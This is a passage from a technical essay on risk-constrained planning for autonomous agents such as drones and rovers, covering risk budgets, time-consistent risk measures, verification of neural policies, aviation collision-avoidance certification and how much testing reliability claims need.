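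A fresh limit can also be too strict. The bridge drone from the first section damages a sensor on 1% of its outward legs, and the rest of the mission then fails with probability 0.005. Suppose no policy can lower that probability once the sensor is damaged. If the drone plans again at the bridge with a limit of 0.0001, it finds no acceptable plan when the sensor is damaged. When the sensor works, the drone can use the whole 0.0001 to fly closer and save time. Its overall failure probability could then be 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.005, or about 0.00015, which is 1.5 times the limit.

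### Carrying the risk budget forward

One remedy is to make the risk budget part of the agent's state. The budget D is the failure probability that the agent may still accept from its present situation on. When the agent chooses an action a, it also gives each possible next state s′ a budget D(s′), such that

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · D(s′) ≤ D

Every failure state has a budget of 1. If the agent stays within its budget from each next state, it also stays within D from the present state, because its failure probability there is the average of its failure probabilities from the next states, with the same weights. At the bridge, the drone with a damaged sensor needs a budget of 0.005. That leaves (0.0001 − 0.01 × 0.005)/0.99, or about 0.00005, for the drone with a working sensor, which should use this limit when it replans.

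If a step fails with probability r and every surviving state gets the same budget, that budget is (D − r)/(1 − r). The same formula gives the change in α from 0.3 to 0.26 in Gagne and Dayan's chain.

The agent must also be able to stay within the budget it has left. Huang and colleagues ensure this for autonomous trucks by always keeping an emergency stop available. Before each step, the planner checks that the budget covers the risk of the step and the risk of a possible stop immediately afterwards. It then subtracts both risks from the budget. If no plan fits the remaining budget at the next step, the truck makes the emergency stop, whose risk the planner has already subtracted.

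This works because their definition of failure excludes collisions with a stationary truck. A drone hovering beside a bridge in a strong wind isn't safe in the same sense. Its developer would need another fallback, such as retreating or landing, and an estimate of how often that fallback fails.

Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters at a junction for each of several planners, with a 1% risk limit. The budgeted planner crashed in 1.0% of them. A planner that relied on optimistic predictions of its later observations crashed in 1.5%. The planner that reset its limit each time crashed in only 0.1%, because the scenario contained just one risky event and its planning was otherwise conservative. A developer who tested only this scenario would therefore miss the error that the racetrack exposes.

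*Vulcan* (2018), a planner for large problems, also tracks past risk. For each sequence of safe states, it computes the combined probability that the actions taken so far would have led to failure. It then uses this probability to set local constraints that keep the whole policy within its risk limit.

### Adjusting α or keeping λ fixed

For total-outcome CVaR, the agent has to adjust α during the mission. In the two-stage example, α must rise from 0.1 to 1.0 in state B, because every mission that reaches B belongs to the worst tenth. At α = 1, the agent keeps to its plan because the gamble's average cost of −0.7 is better than a certain cost of 0. Chow and colleagues' method updates the risk level in the same way. Updating α like this is sound for continuing a finished plan, but using it to search for the best plan leads to the error that Godbout and Durand traced.

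An agent that uses the multiplier method needs neither adjustment. Its policy minimizes cost plus λ times risk, where λ is the penalty for a failure that the developer found before the mission. This sum is an ordinary expectation, so the policy that minimizes it at the start also minimizes it from every state the agent reaches. The agent can replan at any time with the same λ, but it must not search for a new λ that meets the original Δ from its current state.

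In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) prove that, for limits on long-run averages, the equation behind backward recursion still holds at every state the agent can reach if the multiplier is held fixed. But if the original limit is imposed again at one of those states, the policy may no longer be optimal or even permissible.

In an example by Moshe Haviv, a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. With probability one half, it enters a regime with 20% bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise the agent chooses between a lucrative regime with 10% bad states and a safer, less lucrative one. Planning to choose the lucrative regime breaks the limit, because the average over both outcomes is 15%. But an agent that applies the 12.5% limit afresh when it reaches the choice will pick the lucrative regime, because 10% is under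 the limit. The correct limit at that point is 5%, because the average of 5% and 20% is 12.5%.

A fixed λ preserves the guarantee only while the model stays the same. In the earlier example with three routes, λ was about 20,500 minutes and the drone took the 28-minute route, with a failure probability of 0.00001. If a new wind forecast makes every route 20 times as dangerous, the drone takes the same route and fails with probability 0.0002, twice the limit. The planner's output would not show the violation. Whenever the model changes, the agent has to recompute its failure probability and compare it with the remaining risk budget.

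### Execution risk

So far, the agent has known which state it is in. A rover with noisy sensors has only a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In *RAO*, Santana, Thiebaux and Williams (2016) present RAO\*, a planner for such agents. It relies on execution risk, the probability that the agent will fail from now on, given its current belief and the policy it will follow. Execution risk is the conditional failure probability for an agent that can't observe its state exactly.

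*Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) measures the same kind of risk by compounding the failure probability of each action:

risk = 1 − E[(1 − p0)(1 − p1)(1 − p2) …]

Here pk is the probability that the action at step k causes a failure, given the agent's belief at that step. The expectation is over the observations the agent might make. The method also does not allow discounting.

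RAO\* builds a tree of possible actions and observations, starting from the agent's current belief. For beliefs it has not explored, it uses an optimistic estimate of execution risk that is never higher than the lowest risk the agent could achieve. If a branch exceeds the risk limit even with these estimates, the planner discards the whole branch. This saves a lot of computation without losing any permissible plan.

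Santana and colleagues describe the resulting policies as optimal. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) disputes this, saying that the planner does not always return optimal solutions and gives no bound on how far its solutions are from optimal.

An auditor should worry more about what happens when the planner runs out of time. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. If the search stops early, part of the tree has only optimistic estimates, and the planner selects a plan with an estimated risk of 1/4 but a true risk of 3/4. A robot that has a fraction of a second for each decision will often stop early. The agent can use optimistic estimates to discard plans, but it needs pessimistic ones before it accepts a plan.

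### The objection to precommitment

All these remedies can make an agent keep to a plan that met the limit at the start, but such a plan can include alarming decisions. Suppose a mission has a failure limit of 1%, and 2% of missions reach a bad state in which the agent accepts a 40% chance of failure. Those missions add 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%, to the overall chance of failure. If all other failures add 0.2%, the policy meets the limit exactly.

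The limit also becomes looser as the bad state becomes rarer. If 1% of missions reach it, the agent may accept an 80% chance of failure there, and if only 0.8% reach it, the agent may accept certain failure. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who wants to limit how often they are broke and who might win a lottery. The optimal policy is to squander the winnings, because a win is so unlikely that what happens after it hardly affects the average.

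*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover choosing between two tunnels in a cave. Driving over rocks causes 10 units of wheel damage, and the average damage must not exceed 5. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has a 50% chance of being rocky, while tunnel B has no rocks. The rover then receives a sensor reading that raises the probability of rocks in A to 80%. It still drives into A, with an expected damage of 8, because missions with a favourable reading bring the average across all missions down to 5. The paper calls this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction".

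The mission limit Δ still keeps such situations rare. Of the missions that reach a state with a conditional failure probability of 40% or more, at least 40% fail, so at most Δ/0.4 of all missions can reach such a state. That is 2.5% for a limit of 1%, and 0.025% for the bridge drone's limit of 0.0001.

The multiplier method also offers some protection, because the multiplier on risk is the same in every state. At 20,500 minutes per failure, the drone would accept a 40% risk instead of a 5% risk only if this saved at least 0.35 × 20,500 minutes, or about five days. With a looser limit or a more valuable mission, the multiplier could be low enough to make the riskier choice worthwhile.

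A policy that exposes 2% of missions to a 40% risk can have the same total number of failures as any other policy that fails in 1% of missions. Whether a regulator would accept it probably depends on the agent's alternatives. If a drone has lost a motor and every option carries at least a 40% risk, the regulator can only require that motors rarely fail. If the drone could have landed immediately with a 5% risk but continued to finish its inspection, the low average failure rate does little to justify that choice. After a crash, investigators would find from the drone's logs that the agent had estimated the risk at 40% and continued anyway.

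### Limits on degraded states in aviation

Aviation regulators already limit risk in some degraded states as well as on average. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) added section 25.1309(b)(5) to the rules for airliners. It applies when two failures together would be catastrophic and either could remain latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show three things:

- "It is impractical to provide additional fault tolerance."
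- After any single latent failure, the "residual average probability" of catastrophe from all subsequent active failures is "remote", or about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour at most.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

The FAA explained that the old rules allowed it to certify an aircraft in which a latent failure and one more failure could cause a catastrophe. It wanted to limit how often aircraft fly "one failure away from a catastrophic accident", and how dangerous those flights are. Its example is the loss of Lauda Air Flight 004, after which the agency required a third lock on the thrust reverser, so a similar catastrophe would now take three failures instead of two.

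The agency calls the older requirement, an average of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a limit on "average risk", and the new ones limits on "specific risk". Both apply. Suppose a latent failure is present with probability 10⁻⁶, and while it is present, a second failure causes a catastrophe at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. The product is 10⁻⁹, so the design meets the average requirement, but the 10⁻³ rate is 100 times the new limit on residual probability. Likewise, the 40% policy has an acceptable average risk but a high conditional risk in a rare state.

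The comparison isn't exact, since the section concerns hidden equipment failures, whereas the agent knows it is in trouble. But the same rulemaking covers jammed flight controls, which pilots can usually notice. When a control is jammed, any further failures that could prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of 1/1000 or less.

For failures that affect an aircraft's structure, however, the FAA lets the required strength margin depend on how likely the aircraft is to be in the failed state. Regulators therefore sometimes consider more than the average, but these rules don't indicate what limit a regulator would set for an agent's decisions.

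### Time-consistent objectives or a cap

To address the problem of changing plans, Majumdar and Pavone build time-consistent risk measures by nesting and argue that robots should use them. They warn that other measures can lead a robot to seek losses, to judge a situation dangerous even though every possible outcome is favourable, or to declare a problem solvable when it will prove unsolvable in every case.

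Total-outcome CVaR can produce the second of these errors. Suppose a robot may proceed only if its CVaR at α = 2/3 is at most 0. It is equally likely to reach state X or state Y. In X, the cost is 10 with probability 1/3 and −10 otherwise, so the worst two-thirds of cases average 0. In Y, the cost is always 0. The robot may therefore proceed in either state. At the start, however, the worst two-thirds of cases consist of the one-sixth that cost 10 and the half that cost 0, so CVaR is 2.5 and the robot may not proceed. Nested CVaR is 0 at the start, so the robot may proceed there too.

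This is a good argument against judging a robot by the CVaR of its total outcome at a fixed level. The argument doesn't apply to a limit on failure probability, which is an expectation and therefore time-consistent. If the failure probability is below Δ in every possible next state, it is also below Δ at the start.

The remaining worry is that the agent will accept too much risk in a single bad state, which nesting doesn't reliably prevent. Suppose the agent in that state can choose between a 12% and a 40% chance of immediate failure, and it minimizes nested CVaR at α = 0.1. With either option, the worst tenth of cases are all failures, so the objective penalizes both equally for failure. The agent therefore takes the 40% option if it is a minute faster.

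A more direct remedy is to cap the conditional failure probability. Alongside the mission limit, the developer requires that in every state s the mission can reach at step t,

f(t, s) ≤ κ

where f is the failure probability from the recursion in the first section and κ is the cap. A regulator can state κ in the same terms as Δ, for example "no more than 1% from any situation". The recursion already computes f for every state, so the auditor can simply list the reachable states that exceed κ.

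Majumdar and Pavone concede that nested risk measures are harder to interpret than measures of the total outcome, and ask whether the conflict between consistency and interpretability is avoidable. It is avoidable for a yes-or-no failure event, because a failure probability is both consistent and interpretable. Their case for nested measures is stronger when the severity of a failure also matters.

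### What the cap costs

A cap makes the agent give up some performance. Ho and colleagues tested a strict version, in which the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost must stay within the original limit in every situation. They compared it with a planner that applied the limit only at the start. In two versions of a task in which a rover collects rock samples, the rewards were:

| Task | Limit at the start only | Limit in every situation |
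|---|---|---|
| Smaller map | 10.43; 51% of runs broke the stricter limit | 6.52; none did |
| Larger map | 11.98; 41% | 11.77; none did |

The loss was 37% on the smaller map and 2% on the larger one. When the researchers raised the limit so high that it no longer mattered, their algorithm matched an unconstrained planner on the smaller map. Most of the 37% is therefore probably due to the stricter limit, not a weakness of the algorithm. On some problems, the algorithm may also search forever without finding a permissible policy.

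Sometimes no such policy exists. In Haviv's example, half of all runs enter the regime with 20% bad states, so no policy can keep every run below 12.5%. Similarly, if κ is 0.001 and a damaged sensor makes a failure probability of 0.005 unavoidable, the bridge drone violates the cap on 1% of its flights. Under a cap without exceptions, the drone could not take off, even though it meets the mission limit.

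Chong and colleagues suggest imposing limits only on what the agent's decisions can affect. For a cap, this could mean that in states where no action satisfies κ, the agent must take the action with the lowest failure probability. The drone with a damaged sensor would have to fly home by the safest route instead of continuing its inspection. The developer can also limit the share of missions that reach such states, much as the FAA limits latent failures to 1/1000. If that share is too high, the drone needs a better sensor or a second one.

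A cap can also reward an agent for avoiding information. Before Ho and colleagues' rover takes its sensor reading, tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5, which the cap allows. After an unfavourable reading, the expected cost is 8, which exceeds the cap. If the rover could choose whether to use its sensor, it could leave the sensor off and drive into A every time, and it would always meet the cap given what it knew. A developer who caps the conditional failure probability therefore has to specify which checks the agent must make, and when.

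## Computing the failure probability of a finished policy

A finished policy gives an action for every state, and a model of the system gives the probabilities of what follows each action. Together they determine the probability of failure, so an auditor does not need to know which objective produced the policy. Two agents that always choose the same actions have the same probability of failure, even if one minimized nested CVaR and the other minimized average fuel use.

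### The recursion on three states

Let F(k, s) be the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps from state s. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute it with the recursion from the first section, but count the steps left instead of the steps taken:

F(k, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · F(k − 1, s′)

As before, F is 1 in a failure state. With no steps left, it is 0 in every other state. One run therefore gives the failure probability for every mission length up to k.

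For example, a drone can be clear of a bridge, close to it, or in contact with it, which counts as failure. When the drone is clear, the wind pushes it close with probability 0.01 per step. When it is close, the policy steers it away. One step later, the drone is clear with probability 0.899, still close with probability 0.1, and in contact with probability 0.001.

With one step left, the failure probability is 0.001 from "close" and 0 from "clear". With two steps left, it is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 from "clear" and 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 from "close". Continuing in this way gives:

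| Steps left | From "clear" | From "close" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000021 | 0.00112 |
| 10 | 0.000098 | 0.00120 |
| 11 | 0.000109 | 0.00121 |

If missions start in "clear", the drone meets a limit of 0.0001 on missions of up to ten steps, but not on longer ones. The calculation doesn't use a cost, a discount factor or α.

The state must include everything the policy uses to choose an action. If the agent tracks its cost so far or its remaining risk budget, that number belongs in s. If the policy picks actions at random, the recursion averages over them.

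Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, applied this kind of check to small neural networks whose weights were written directly by language models, without training. The language models were given a model of the task and the requirement to meet. Starting from the initial state, a program looked up the network's action in each state and added every state that could follow, until it found no new ones. The software tool Storm then used the resulting model to compute the probability of meeting the requirement. In all 18 runs, across three environments, the first version of the network reached the best achievable probability.

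In another test, with a fuel-reserve requirement, one language model edited its network to agree more closely with a list of optimal actions. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network no longer met the requirement. Once given the computed probability, the language model repaired the network in one round. An auditor therefore can't just measure how often a policy agrees with a trusted one instead of computing the probability, because the few disagreements may be in states that determine whether the policy meets the requirement.

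Gross's result also depends on a fallback rule. If the network picks an unavailable action, the program substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. The computed probability therefore applies to a deployed agent only if it uses the same network and the same rule.

### Neural networks and continuous states

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list all its states, and a neural network may switch from one action to another at any point. Bacci and Parker's algorithm, MOSAIC, handles this by replacing single states with boxes, each of which covers a range of values for every variable. A box might contain all positions between 2.0 and 2.1 metres from the bridge and all speeds between 0.3 and 0.4 metres per second. The algorithm has four steps:

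1. Bound the network's outputs over the whole box. If the bounds don't settle which action it picks, halve the box and try again, until each part has a single action.
2. Move each part forward one step, using arithmetic on ranges. The result is a new box that contains every state the system could have reached.
3. Treat a box as a failure if any point in it is a failure state.
4. Run the recursion over the boxes. Where a box has several parts, use the highest failure probability among them.

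None of these approximations can lower the result, so it is an upper bound on the failure probability from every state in the starting box. If half of a box has a failure probability of 0 and the other half 0.2, the bound for the whole box is at least 0.2. The algorithm can then split the box and may prove that half of it is safe.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a cart that balances a pole, which has four. The networks had three layers of 64 units, and a simulated fault made each action run twice with probability 0.2. For a mission of seven steps, the pendulum required about 160,000 abstract states at first and 225,000 after refinement, and the cart required about 75,000. The computations took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart on a desktop computer. Bacci and Parker proved that the pendulum couldn't fail within seven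 steps from some of its starting positions. A drone that makes ten decisions a second takes seven steps in 0.7 seconds, so a seven-step guarantee would cover only a small part of an inspection.

Most newer tools check one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. A tool can prove that no sensor reading within a stated noise range makes the network choose "forward". Only three of the more than 15 entries in the survey's tool comparison cover several steps. When a tool follows a policy over time, its bounds on the reachable states grow looser with every step, and tightening them requires more and more splitting.

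A proof about single decisions doesn't give a failure probability for the mission. A drone that never flies straight at an obstacle can still enter a narrow gap from which every action leads to a collision. Marzari and colleagues similarly point out that small errors can be harmless at each step but add up to a failure.

Another approach is to find a certificate instead of following the policy step by step. A certificate is a function V of the state that is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, never rises on average under the policy, and is at least 10,000 in every failure state. Since the average of V stays at or below 1, the same argument as for the entropic bound shows that the probability of V reaching 10,000 is at most 0.0001, however long the mission lasts.

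Developers can train a second neural network to serve as V, but they must prove that it has these properties everywhere. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) develops such certificates for systems that move continuously under random disturbances. It reports that existing neural policies often fail to reach a high enough probability of safety, so developers retrain them without clear guidance on what to improve.

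Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because the network's internal memory is part of the state. Bounds that include memory values the policy can never produce may be too loose to be useful. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) instead samples the memory values that occur under the trained policy. The method scales to teams of agents, but it gives an estimate with a stated confidence, not a proof.

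### Rounding in the safe direction

Many developers put continuous variables on a grid. The recursion then runs quickly, but rounding errors can make a policy look safer than it is.

*Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2023) studies a solar-powered rover that has to drive out of a dark crater before its battery runs down. The rover has an average of one fault per kilometre, and each fault stops it for five hours. The state is the rover's position, the time and the energy in its battery. With time in steps of one hour and energy in steps of 100 watt-hours, there are about 2.5 million states.

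Their settings show how rounding causes errors. Each wait takes 5,000 seconds, or about 1.4 hours, and uses 111 watt-hours in the dark. If the recursion rounds to the nearest grid point, each wait takes one hour and uses 100 watt-hours. Ten waits in a row then appear to take ten hours instead of almost 14, and to use 1,000 watt-hours instead of 1,111.

For energy, the remedy is to round down, because extra charge never makes the rover less safe. No single direction is safe for time. Arriving later may mean missing the sunlight or just catching it, depending on how the shadows move. The recursion therefore tries both neighbouring hours and keeps the worse result:

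V(s) = the minimum over actions a of the maximum over {earlier hour, later hour} of E[V(rounded next state)]

Here V is the computed probability that the rover fails to reach safety. To evaluate a fixed policy, an auditor drops the minimum and uses the policy's own action.

The researchers compared this method with rounding to the nearest point and with interpolation between grid points. They simulated a million drives from each of 100 starting states with predicted risks between 1% and 90%. They classed a prediction as dangerous if the actual failure rate exceeded it by more than 0.1 percentage points. All the dangerous predictions came from the other two methods.

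This is good evidence for the method at the risk levels Lamarre and colleagues tested. For a drone with a limit of 0.0001, however, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points (0.001) is ten times the limit. The method can also miss a brief peak in risk between two grid times, and they leave the choice of a fine enough grid to future work. The caution also accumulates over long drives. Each wait in the dark now uses 200 watt-hours in the model, so a safe policy may appear to fail.

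### ACAS X

Aviation regulators have accepted an agent whose objective differed from its safety target. ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. It succeeds TCAS, a system of hand-written rules that large passenger aircraft must carry.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the system's developers computed its policy by modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process with up to 10 million states. A near-collision carries a large penalty, an alert carries a small one, and reversing or strengthening an alert adds a further penalty. The developers used backward recursion to minimize the average total penalty, which took about ten minutes on one processor thread, and stored the result in a table of about 300 megabytes.

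The team chose the costs and adjusted them until the system behaved well, so they don't represent money or lives. This is like the multiplier method's search for a suitable penalty on failure, but with several penalties to set at once.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes 15 months of this work. In each of nine rounds, the team computed a new table, simulated it on millions of encounters, and compared the outcomes with those of TCAS, which ACAS X had to match or beat on every measure. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS but told pilots to climb or descend more often. The team then raised the general cost of alerts and added a cost that grew with the change in vertical speed the alert required. The final version gave 28% fewer of these disruptive alerts than TCAS.

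The main safety measure was the risk ratio:

risk ratio = Pr(near-collision with the system) / Pr(near-collision without it)

A near-collision means two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X. Holland and colleagues separately counted the near-collisions that the system itself caused, since a low total could hide them. For these, the ratio was 1.62% for TCAS and 0.81% for ACAS X.

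All these figures depend on a model of how aircraft meet. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe the American model, which uses 427,367 encounters from 134 radar sites. One of its predecessors used 1,683 encounters from 12 sites. The model draws a starting situation at random and then changes the aircraft's motion from moment to moment. It preserves relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes.

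Developers test on several sets of encounters, which *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes as generally accepted standards for such systems. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the probability of a near-collision per encounter for a later version of ACAS X:

| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|
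| LLCEM (US radar model) | 5,956,128 | 0.000218 | 0.000174 |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 0.000436 | 0.000363 |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 0.0411 | 0.0187 |

ACAS X was safer on all three sets of encounters, but its near-collision probability was about 100 times higher on the last set than on the first. An absolute probability is therefore useful only if the encounters used to estimate it resemble those the aircraft will meet in service.

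The risk ratio avoids part of this problem. If aircraft have twice as many encounters as expected, near-collisions double both with and without the system, so the ratio stays the same. But to show that a system meets an absolute target, an auditor also needs the encounter rate. With one encounter per 1,000 flight hours, the first row of the table gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ near-collisions per hour for ACAS X. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) states that fewer than one near-collision in ten is an actual collision, so the collision rate would be below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

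The simulations tested the complete system, which matters because its behaviour isn't exactly the optimum the recursion found. In flight, both aircraft's positions are uncertain, so the system averages the table's costs over the possible states. It also adds other costs, for example to stop it advising a descent near the ground. The value in the table is therefore neither a failure probability nor the exact average cost of the policy in service. The team also flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. These encounters helped check the simulator but were far too few to measure the rate of near-collisions.

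RTCA, an American standards organization, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. Its standard for the version on large aircraft, DO-385A, specifies the required performance and tests and gives the decision logic as computer code. The FAA's order TSO-C219 contains instructions for manufacturers on implementing it, and Volume IV of Annex 10 to the international aviation convention sets out the required functions and performance. The regulators could assess one fixed policy by its outcomes, without having to decide whether the costs adjusted over 15 months were right.

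### Calibrating α

A developer with a nested agent can use the same approach. The level α becomes a setting to adjust, like the alert costs of ACAS X, and the failure probability decides which setting to keep:

1. Choose several values of α and compute a policy for each.
2. Fix each policy and run the recursion for its failure probability, without discounting.
3. Discard every policy above the limit Δ.
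4. From those that remain, keep the one with the lowest average flight time, or whatever else the operator cares about.

With this approach, the developer never uses the nested value as evidence, so it does not matter that the value is too loose a bound to show compliance.

It is tempting to save work by starting with a high α and lowering it until the agent passes, on the assumption that a lower α always makes the agent safer. But nested CVaR can reverse the ranking of two routes, so this assumption is wrong. Suppose a drone has three routes, and failure costs as much as 10,000 minutes of flight:

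- The fast route takes 20 minutes, and a single event causes failure with probability 0.0004.
- The sheltered route takes 25 minutes and, as before, fails only after three 1% events, with probability 0.000001.
- The open route takes 26 minutes, and a single event causes failure with probability 0.0002.

The nested value of each route is its flight time plus 10,000 times its failure-only value:

| α | Fast | Sheltered | Open | Failure probability of the agent's choice |
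|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 25.01 | 28 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 25.08 | 30 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 35 | 46 | 0.000001 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 105 | 66 | 0.0002 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 10,025 | 226 | 0.0002 |

With a limit of 0.0001, the agent meets the limit at α = 0.5 and 0.1 but exceeds it at 1, 0.05 and 0.01. A developer who chose 0.01 to be careful would get an agent that fails 200 times as often as the one at 0.1. The multiplier method's search for λ can converge because raising λ never raises the computed risk. A search over α has no such guarantee, so the developer has to check every policy individually. Meeting the limit at 0.5 and 0.1 doesn't show that the agent would meet it at 0.3.

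Calibration can also fail to find a policy that meets the limit, since it considers only policies that nested CVaR produces. In that case, the developer should use the multiplier method.

### A nested objective for almost any policy

Shapiro and Li's November 2026 result, mentioned in the first section, shows that time consistency does little to restrict an agent's behaviour, although developers sometimes present it as evidence of good design. Shapiro and Li start from a finished policy and construct nested risk measures for which it is optimal in every state.

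Let Z̄ be the cost of the given policy's next step, which depends on what happens in that step. For each alternative policy π, let C(π) be the set of outcomes in which π costs at least as much as the given policy. The main assumption is that this set always has a positive probability, so that no alternative is better in every outcome. The new risk measure of a cost Z is

the highest value, over all π, of ρ(Z − Z̄), computed only within C(π)

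where ρ is an ordinary risk measure such as CVaR. The given policy always gets a value of 0, because its cost minus itself is 0. Each alternative gets at least 0, because the measure includes the set of outcomes in which it does no better. Working backward through the mission then shows that the given policy is optimal at every step.

For example, a drone can fly under a bridge in four minutes, but there is a 1% chance that a gust makes it crash, which carries a penalty of 10,000. Flying around the bridge always takes five minutes. The detour is worse only when there is no gust, so the set C for the detour contains only the outcomes without a gust. Within that set, the detour takes one minute longer, so the new measure gives it a value of 1 and the route under the bridge a value of 0. The route under the bridge is therefore optimal and time-consistent under the new measure, even though the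 drone crashes on 1% of flights.

No regulator would choose this measure in advance, because it depends on the policy it is used to evaluate and can give different values to two costs with the same distribution. Committing to nested CVaR at a stated α before training does restrict the developer. But almost any policy could fit a data sheet that specifies only "a time-consistent nested risk objective".

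### When the objective still matters

A computed failure probability applies to only one policy, so the developer has to repeat the calculation after retraining the agent. Even an α that previously produced a passing policy may now produce a different one, especially if training involves randomness. The objective affects how likely the new policy is to pass. An agent that keeps learning in service has no finished policy, but its developer can let a copy learn and install each new version only after computing its failure probability.

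If an agent plans during the mission, its policy consists of the planner, the objective and the time available for each decision. If the planner always returns the same action in the same state, the usual recursion works. If the action depends on how long the planner searches, the auditor can take the highest failure probability over all the actions it might return in each state. This gives a valid but probably loose upper bound.

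The calculation also depends on the model. An auditor can repeat it with less favourable probabilities, and *VeRecycle* (2025) gives a method for reclaiming guarantees from an existing certificate after a system's dynamics change. Neither helps with events that nobody thought to include in the model. When such an event occurs, the agent's behaviour depends on habits it learned from its objective and its training model, such as keeping a distance from obstacles, as Ahmadi and colleagues' cautious rovers probably did.

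Two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS advised one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the TCAS rules didn't allow the reversal of advice that would have prevented the collision. The model behind ACAS X treats pilots' responses as uncertain, so the system's developers could compute advice for crews that don't respond as expected.

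## How much testing each kind of claim needs

Without a model that the auditor trusts, the developer has to test the finished policy by running it many times. Showing that the failure probability is below Δ takes about 3/Δ missions without a failure. Bounding total-outcome CVaR at level α takes more than 3/α missions and requires a known upper limit on the cost. For a nested value, records of whole missions are usually not enough, however many there are.

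### The zero-failure rule

Suppose each mission fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that N missions all succeed is (1 − p)ᴺ. If the policy breaks the limit, p is above Δ and this probability is below (1 − Δ)ᴺ. The developer chooses N so that it is at most 5%:

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − Δ) ≈ 3/Δ

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small Δ, ln(1 − Δ) is about −Δ. A limit of one in 1,000 requires 2,995 missions. The bridge drone's limit of 0.0001 requires 29,956 half-hour missions, or about 15,000 flight hours. A limit of one failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

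The "95% confidence" in this result means that a drone over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record, not that the drone is safe with probability 95%.

A drone that meets the limit can easily fail this test. The one in the first section had a failure probability of 0.00007, so it would get through 29,956 missions without a failure only 12% of the time. The developer can plan a longer test that allows some failures:

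| Failures allowed | Missions for Δ = 0.001 | Missions for Δ = 0.0001 | Hours for 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 | 4.7 billion |
| 3 | 7,800 | 78,000 | 7.8 billion |
| 10 | 17,000 | 170,000 | 17 billion |

The developer has to choose a row before testing starts. Planning for no failures but extending the test to 47,000 missions if one occurs gives a drone at the limit a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the developer changes the policy after a failure, the count starts again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the tests must use the same version of the software as the claim.

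The rule also assumes that test missions are independent and sampled from the conditions the agent will meet in service. Suppose a drone fails with probability 0.00002 on calm days and 0.01 on gusty days, and one day in ten is gusty. Its average failure probability is about 0.001, ten times the limit. If the developer flies all 30,000 test missions on ten days, there is a 35% chance that every day is calm, in which case the drone passes more often than not. Its overall chance of passing is 19%. If the missions were spread over 30,000 separate days, the drone would almost certainly fail the test.

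*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures require more additional testing than the same number of scattered failures. An auditor should therefore ask for the dates and conditions of the test missions as well as their number.

### Three statements of the limit

Engineers have known for decades that testing can't verify the strictest reliability targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before its first failure. Observing that failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000. A test with reasonable error rates requires three failures, which would take 342 years even with 10,000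 copies.

Finding and fixing bugs doesn't bring a program to the target failure rate much sooner. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the falling failure rate of one experimental program and estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours without failure is

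t₀ / (t₀ + t)

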